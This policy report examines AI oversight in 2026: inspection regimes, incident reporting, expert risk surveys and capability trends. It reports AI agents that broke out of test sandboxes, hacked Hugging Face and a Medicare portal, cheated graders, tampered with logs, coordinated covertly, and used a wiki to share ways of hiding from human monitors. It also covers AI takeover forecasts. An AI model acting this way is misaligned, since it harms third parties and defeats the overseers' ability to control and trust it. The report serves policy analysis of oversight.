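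Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that Trump compared warnings about AI with earlier warnings about climate change, which he considers exaggerated. The comparison proves little, because warnings about AI could be accurate even if those about climate change were exaggerated.

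In New Delhi, Kratsios had argued more fully that rules based on speculative risks protect established companies, keep poorer countries out of the AI economy and give central authorities tools for "tyrannical control". He also said that AI governance must be local because people's needs differ. His point about established companies has some force, since a large developer can afford a compliance department and a start-up may not be able to, although the state laws avoid much of this problem by exempting small firms from most duties. His point about control also has some force, because an authority able to inspect every large data centre would hold considerable power. Differing needs are a good reason to let countries set their own rules for AI in schools or hospitals, but local governance is poorly suited to dealing with an agent that breaks into computers in another country, as OpenAI's did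 in Australia.

The US position is also not absolute, as the administration objects more to an authority above governments than to agreements between them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in coordinating on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). Bessent's alert system is coordination of this kind.

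Many developing countries worry instead that rules will arrive before they have the means to follow them. Indonesia's minister told the Geneva session that a single set of rules for everyone would be neither realistic nor fair, and summed up her position as "capacity before compliance" (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). That position is compatible with strict rules for frontier models, which Indonesia does not build. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China has not said publicly that it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese AI company.

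### What an international inspectorate would need

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June that he favoured the idea. The IAEA can do its work because it has something to measure, a right of access, and a way to make a state that cheats face consequences.

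The IAEA's inspectors measure nuclear material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can weigh it, seal it and count it again later. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the computation used in training. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would then need:

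10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, these chips would draw some 40 megawatts, which inspectors could probably detect from electricity records. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, so a developer could hide it more easily among ordinary data centres. Inspectors who looked only for runs above 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. Weights are also much harder to track than plutonium, because a thief can copy them without removing the original.

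Inspectors would find it harder to get access to AI data centres than it was to get access to nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate that exempted the leading powers in the same way would have little to inspect. The United States and China would both have to admit foreign inspectors to the data centres of their most valuable companies, and the inspectors would need a way to verify a training run without being able to steal the model.

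When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as it did on Iran from 2006. The United States and China can each veto sanctions. Nuclear inspections also depend on the consent of the inspected state. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

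No international body has these three things for frontier AI. The network of testing institutes has measurement methods but no right of access, and the UN's panel and Dialogue have neither. The European Commission comes closest because it has a compute threshold and can demand access to a model and impose fines. But its powers depend on the EU market and do not cover models used only for military purposes.

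The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on verifiable limits, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. In early December there was no such agreement. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes a more modest proposal, a global compact of minimum safeguards against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and against irreversible loss of control. The compact would not need a central regulator. Countries without frontier developers could support it through their control of markets, public purchasing and energy, for example by refusing to buy from companies that fall short. They would still need a way to verify those companies' claims.

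## What public bodies did in the AI incidents of 2026

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026 during the companies' training or tests. Public bodies mostly heard about the break-ins afterwards from the company or the victim, in one case almost three months later. No authority is known to have ordered either company to stop a test. In December, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses in widely used encryption before telling the public.

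### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes warning signs dating back to May.

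| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get round OpenAI's network limits. An OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time. |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents that are exchanging messages and probing the network. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down. |
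| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals a separate break-in, by agents, to the company's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the test. |
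| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Tom's Hardware, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and ended the attack two days later. Hugging Face also contacted the authorities. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after the FBI had been notified. The FBI is therefore the first public body known to have heard of the breach, although the exact date is unknown.

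OpenAI says it realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Two people told Reuters that it realised on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its announcement, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. If they are right, OpenAI waited four days before telling the victim. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so a regulator would need to establish which date is correct.

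### Which authorities OpenAI had to tell

OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, the supplier of the compromised software, outside lawyers and a security firm, but no public authority. OpenAI may not have had to notify one in the United States. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident in the same way. Since nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the exception for models that deceive their developer applied.

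That exception does not cover deception in a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's test was arguably not designed to provoke deception, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure that there had been any deception, since the agents might simply have used every means available. They thought it would be hardest to show that the breach demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

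They wrote in July, and evidence published in August strengthens the case for deception. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. But this evidence doesn't settle whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California would struggle to penalise OpenAI for failing to file a report that the law may not have required.

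The EU's duty to report serious incidents is broader, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office, though the date of its report is not public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

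No specialised AI regulator could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test while the attack was under way. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, 20 days after the attack ended. The American and British testing centres cannot give such orders, and California's attorney general would have needed a court order. The FBI can investigate computer crimes, but it does not supervise AI tests. OpenAI shut down the test on its own initiative, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

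### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the most detailed outside investigation. OpenAI invited them and set the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test.

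Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at those seven days. This left out most of the warning signs and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about the week the investigators studied, but it doesn't explain why staff let the test continue in June.

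In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that groups such as METR depend on a company's goodwill for their next chance to study its models. He wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers. A public investigator with legal powers could choose the period to examine and question the staff who made the decisions. It would still need people who could understand the records, and many people with that skill work for AI companies or for groups like METR.

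Members of Congress had to rely on letters, which are only requests. On 31 July Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, sent questions on 10 August and received an answer three weeks later. Casar (2026) called it "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. A committee can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, but Casar had not obtained one.

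In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The European Commission also used its power under the AI Act to demand information from OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, almost four months after the company disclosed the breach. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost OpenAI far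 more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

A central question is whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI helps his case by acknowledging in its own report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Proving a public nuisance may be harder, because the state must show a danger to the general public, and the known damage fell mainly on one company.

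OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The reply shows that the problem is difficult, but it is a weak answer on foreseeability. If every developer knew models sometimes misbehave this way, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

The suit could also make companies less candid. OpenAI published a detailed account that the law may not have required, and Bonta can now use it in court. A legal duty to disclose would reduce this problem, because companies would have to publish the same facts whether or not they wanted to.

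### The Medicare portal

Australia's government learned of a break-in to one of its systems 83 days after it happened. On 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister gave to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

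OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The message went to a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

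Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed in a speech at the UN that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the incident may also have affected three other government systems. Albanese said at the time that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patient records.

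The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now plans an AI safety law for 2027. If the planned duty to report incidents had been in force, it could have saved about four weeks, the time between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that record, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents. The nine-day delay inside the government is easier to fix, for example by giving developers a single contact point that staff watch around the clock.

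### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found its first cases. It reviewed more than 141,000 records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents in all.

In an assessment published that month, Anthropic wrote that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. The lack of concealment matters because, under the American state laws, a company that mistakenly let an agent attack real businesses could have no duty to tell the state if nobody was hurt or deceived.

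It is not publicly known which authority Anthropic informed first, or when. The AI Office later sent the company a formal request for information.

### The encryption weaknesses of December

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found them separately during testing. The companies had told the US government before the announcement, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

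On 2 December, before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption standards, which the companies say the discovery does not affect. Britain's cyber security agency heard about the weaknesses from the US government. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the agency confirmed that the finding was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

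The companies had good reasons to give this warning early. Security researchers have long reported flaws privately so that others can fix them before criminals find out, and a company that does so gains credit. OpenAI followed this custom in July, when it told the supplier of its compromised software about a flaw one day after investigating the damage. It had no comparable routine for reporting agents that misbehave, and reporting one also means admitting a failure, which can lead to a lawsuit.

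Voluntary disclosure worked well here for the US government, but other countries depended on what it chose to share. Britain received a briefing, but it is unknown which other governments did, or how soon.

### What a legal duty would have added

A duty to report would have done little to speed up OpenAI's public disclosure in July. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied and OpenAI's account is accurate, the deadline would have fallen on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. If OpenAI had known since 16 July, the deadline would have been 19 July, a day before it told Hugging Face.

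A duty to report near misses could have mattered much more. On 5 July OpenAI staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. With a 24-hour deadline, like the one South Korea has drafted, a regulator would have received a report by 6 July, before the tests resumed and five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. To act on the report, the regulator would have needed expert staff and the power to order a pause, and it might still have missed the danger. OpenAI wrote that its own incident leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

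Another incident provides the strongest evidence that compulsion helps. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. After the Hugging Face breach, Casar and another Democrat, Pat Ryan, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the company did file a report with the Commission, whose oversight is backed by law. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so OpenAI may have filed it only after the Reuters story.

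The AI Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, which leaves room for omissions. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another case, the "RubyGems" incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report serious security failures and unexpected dangerous behaviour even if nobody has been harmed. The requirement would cover models that a company uses only internally, and an agency could update the rules and investigate. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, far less than OpenAI published voluntarily. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, with a full report once the company has contained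 the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. This would answer much of the complaint that staff would be filling in forms when they should be stopping an attack, although an agency could still receive more reports than its staff can read.

| Event | First public body informed | Delay | Legal basis | Consequence by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | FBI; OpenAI also told the EU AI Office | FBI: at most about nine days; AI Office: unknown | FBI: unknown; AI Office: EU AI Act | EU information requests, Alabama subpoena, California lawsuit |
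| Medicare portal, June | Services Australia | 83 days | No AI-specific duty | Taskforce, review and planned law |
| Anthropic's four incidents, disclosed July to September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | EU information requests |
| German wiki, 2026 | EU AI Office is the only one known | Unknown | EU AI Act | No known penalty |
| Encryption weaknesses, announced in December | US government; agency unknown | Unknown, but before the public | No known duty | British confirmation; both companies sped up their move to newer standards |

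## How mandates compare with expert assessments of the risks

Many experts outside public bodies expect AI to cause a serious disaster, but their estimates of how likely a global catastrophe is differ by a factor of ten or more. Public bodies have more power over some of these risks than others. Several governments can test whether a model can break into networks. But no authority has clear power to limit how far companies use AI to build better AI, even though the most alarming forecasts depend on companies doing this.

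### What surveys of experts find

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a roughly 15% chance of such an event by that year.

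The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| AI progress before 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

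A second panel was more pessimistic about the next few years. MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

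The MIT survey's figure is far above LEAP's 15%, even though both surveys used the same financial threshold. The true gap is smaller, because the MIT definition also counts harm to democracy and privacy, and its 18 risks overlap. People also tend to give higher probabilities when a question splits a danger into many parts. Ministers would still get very different impressions of the risk depending on which survey they read.

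Older surveys asked about extinction. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers how likely human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was, using four versions of the question. The median answer was 5% on three versions and 10% on the fourth, according to its *FAQ*. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that these scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

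### Christiano, Hinton and the AI Futures Project

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions on Earth, and no person, including the US president, could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

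A week later, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and higher if developers race ahead without precautions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his three-year figure is close to 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he speaks as a private citizen.

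Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months. He admits that few people share this view. No public body could order such a halt today. The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable models and the hardware that holds them, but it doesn't clearly cover training algorithms.

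Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by bringing its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group now expects an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast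 had put the chance of the speed-up implied by METR's figures at under 4%.

They acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made errors. Their conclusion also depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

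### Researchers who expect no catastrophe

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI will change society as electricity and the internet did. They reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, for instance by strengthening the defences of possible targets. They think drastic measures could make things worse. For example, if a law allowed only a few companies to hold powerful models, everyone would depend on those companies' security.

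Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how slowly people and institutions put new technology to use, so rapid gains on tests do not refute it. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) they warned readers against treating one disappointing model as proof of their thesis.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that talk of existential risk works mainly as an ideological distraction, because nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or uncontrollable, lethal misalignment by 2025. That evidence is now out of date. In 2026 AI agents broke out of tests at two companies, and METR found that AI was speeding up AI research at one of them. Neither development amounts to the lethal misalignment the paper had in mind, but sceptics can no longer rely on a complete lack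 of relevant evidence.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes where AI is heading from how fast it will get there, two questions that disputes about AI risk often combine. The second matters more for public bodies, because a government that expects highly capable AI in 30 years has time to set up a regulator, while one that expects it in 2027 would have to rely on existing laws.

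### Why the probabilities are hard to check

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first forecaster will look only slightly better, because that outcome was 99% likely on one view and 90% likely on the other. Nobody can test forecasts of global catastrophe the way weather forecasters test theirs, by making hundreds of predictions a year and counting the mistakes.

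Researchers can instead check whether people who predict smaller events well hold different views on the large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022 and is comparing its short-term forecasts with what happened. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves the link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk open until more questions reach their deadlines in 2030.

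Even short-term forecasts about a measured quantity can be hard to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the margin of error for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, so her original forecast may have been fairly good.

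Survey results also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median chance of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. LEAP's experts, who include economists as well as computer scientists, gave 10% for mass death even if progress is rapid. The two questions differ, but the summit's respondents were also a less neutral group, since people who consider the danger negligible have little reason to attend. Surveying only AI researchers does not remove the problem. They know the technology best, but they may have chosen their field because they were optimistic about it, and few study epidemics or war.

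LEAP's answers also predate much of the relevant evidence. The survey closed on 10 June, before the Hugging Face breach became public and five months before METR's estimate for Anthropic. The experts might give higher figures now, or they might think the rapid scenario more likely without changing the figures they gave for it.

### Risks set against powers

For each of four risks, the matrix shows which bodies assess it and which authorities can act on a particular model. California and New York can also seek fines when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, but they can't stop a model.

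| Risk | Who assesses it | Who can restrict a model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | UK institute, CAISSI, NSA | European Commission; US government, for foreign users | British and American testers cannot delay a release |
| Biological and chemical weapons | UK institute, CAISSI | European Commission | The White House's review has no test for these |
| Loss of control | UN panel, International AI Safety Report, UK institute, EU scientific panel | European Commission, for models on sale | Powers over models still under test are disputed |
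| AI-automated AI research | UK institute, METR | No authority with a clear power | The activity takes place inside companies |

The American entry for cyberattack needs explaining because the US government does have a compulsory power over frontier models, which it took from trade law. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order that set up the voluntary review, the government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they would not protect Americans from a dangerous model sold at home or stop a company from using one in its own research.

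AI research automated by AI is the clearest case of a risk that many people assess but nobody can act on. The UK institute told the Prime Minister that it saw evidence of AI speeding up development. China's standards committee warned of recursive self-improvement in September. METR made the most detailed estimate and reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

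Most public powers apply when a company sells or releases a model. A developer could spend a year using an unreleased model to design its successor. California receives only summaries of the risks from such use, and the EU's exemption for research before release may prevent the Commission from acting. The SAFE AI Act in Congress and California's SB 27 would create powers over such internal use, but neither is law.

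Two dangers that worried LEAP's forecasters do not appear in the matrix. When asked how a major AI disaster might happen, the forecasters most often cited errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, along with cyberattacks. The testing institutes concentrate on what a model could do by itself or when used by an attacker, and pay less attention to ordinary mistakes. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems do cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure.

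Forecasters also often named military AI among their main concerns. Governments left it out of the UN panel's mandate, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes.

### How fast models change compared with institutions

METR measures progress with a "time horizon". It gives models a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much sooner than a person would.

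*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table applies this growth rate to several official timetables.

| Process | Duration | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| White House review before release | 30 days | 1.2 times |
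| EU inquiry into OpenAI, from the disclosure of the Hugging Face breach to early December | 4.5 months | 2.4 times |
| Gap between the UN panel's annual reports | 12 months | 10 times |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 18 months | 32 times |

A 30-day review is short enough that its findings will still describe the best available models fairly well, but a year between reports is too long. The UN panel's July report cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the horizon, which would mean three- to eightfold growth in a year. The panel can use its shorter briefs to update its findings between yearly reports.

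The exact horizon is much less certain than the upward trend. In March, METR (2026) estimated that errors in the assumed length of tasks might be inflating the best models' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, and it could not rule out a 60% cut. At the current pace, growth in horizons would offset a 30% cut in about two months.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that a tenfold increase in a year need not reflect the same gain in ability each time.

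The most serious objection is that companies' real work differs from METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's AI use. The extrapolated horizon, meaning the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If both measures grew at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would put AI's horizon on real work about 18 months behind the extrapolation. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay could lengthen.

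METR's results support part of this objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. Training works best when a computer can check the answer, and checking is harder for a choice such as which research idea to pursue.

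These limits matter more for forecasts of fully automated research than for cyber risk. A computer can easily check whether an attack on a network has succeeded, so hacking is the kind of task at which models have improved fastest. Governments therefore have good reason to use METR's trend as a rough guide to how quickly cyber assessments go out of date, but less reason to use it to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

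### From a finding to a decision

Expert findings can spread quickly. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts five days later. By the end of the month, the Labour MP Liam Byrne had raised Anthropic's redactions with the Prime Minister, apparently with this assessment in mind. None of this obliged anyone to decide whether Anthropic should change how it does research.

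No government has to respond to findings from the UK institute or the UN panel, and the AI Office doesn't have to investigate when the EU's scientific panel issues an alert. These bodies can embarrass a government that ignores them, but only if the public hears about the findings and cares.

Transport safety offers a stronger model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines or railways. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires a written reply within 90 days. The secretary can refuse, but must do so on the record. A similar rule would suit the UK institute, which already has findings it could send to ministers. It would suit the UN panel less well, because the panel is not allowed to make recommendations.

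LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The June directive did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. Some forecasters named the European Commission's power under Article 93 as the earliest plausible route to one. If these estimates and those of the AI Futures Project are both roughly right, AI that can replace top researchers will probably exist before any of these governments has restricted an initial release.

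### Whether to act on contested judgement

Governments have mostly listened to expert warnings without giving anyone new powers. Burnham quoted the UK institute's warning in Parliament a day after it was written, the EU called a special meeting of its scientific panel, and members of Congress drafted three bills. Critics who accuse institutions of ignoring the warnings still have a strong case on results, because Christiano and the AI Futures Project have called for a pause in at least some frontier development and no government has ordered one.

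One objection is that experts disagree too much to justify such powers. LEAP's median expert put the risk of mass death by 2030 at 1% even if AI progress is rapid, while Christiano gives about 10% for a takeover within a single year. These estimates don't directly contradict each other, because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but a legislator could reasonably be unsure which estimate to rely on. X-Risk Daily, a news digest, reports that analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have warned that requiring approval before release could become a "kill switch" on innovation.

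Disagreement about the probability of a disaster is a weaker argument against regulation when even the low estimates are serious. LEAP's figure for slow progress by 2030 is a 0.08% chance of losing a tenth of the world's population, or about 830 million people. That is equivalent to about 660,000 expected deaths, and governments regulate aircraft and medicines to prevent far fewer. However, nobody can verify the 0.08%, and the same reasoning could justify almost any law if the imagined disaster were large enough. The calculation also does not show that a particular power would reduce the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures because some could increase it.

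Their argument is much weaker against powers to obtain information. If the main problem is uncertainty, incident reports, access for independent testers and checks on companies' claims are useful whoever turns out to be right. An unnecessary audit would use only some of a company's money and staff time. Such measures also have bipartisan support. In May 2026, Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden, jointly urged Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims, according to X-Risk Daily.

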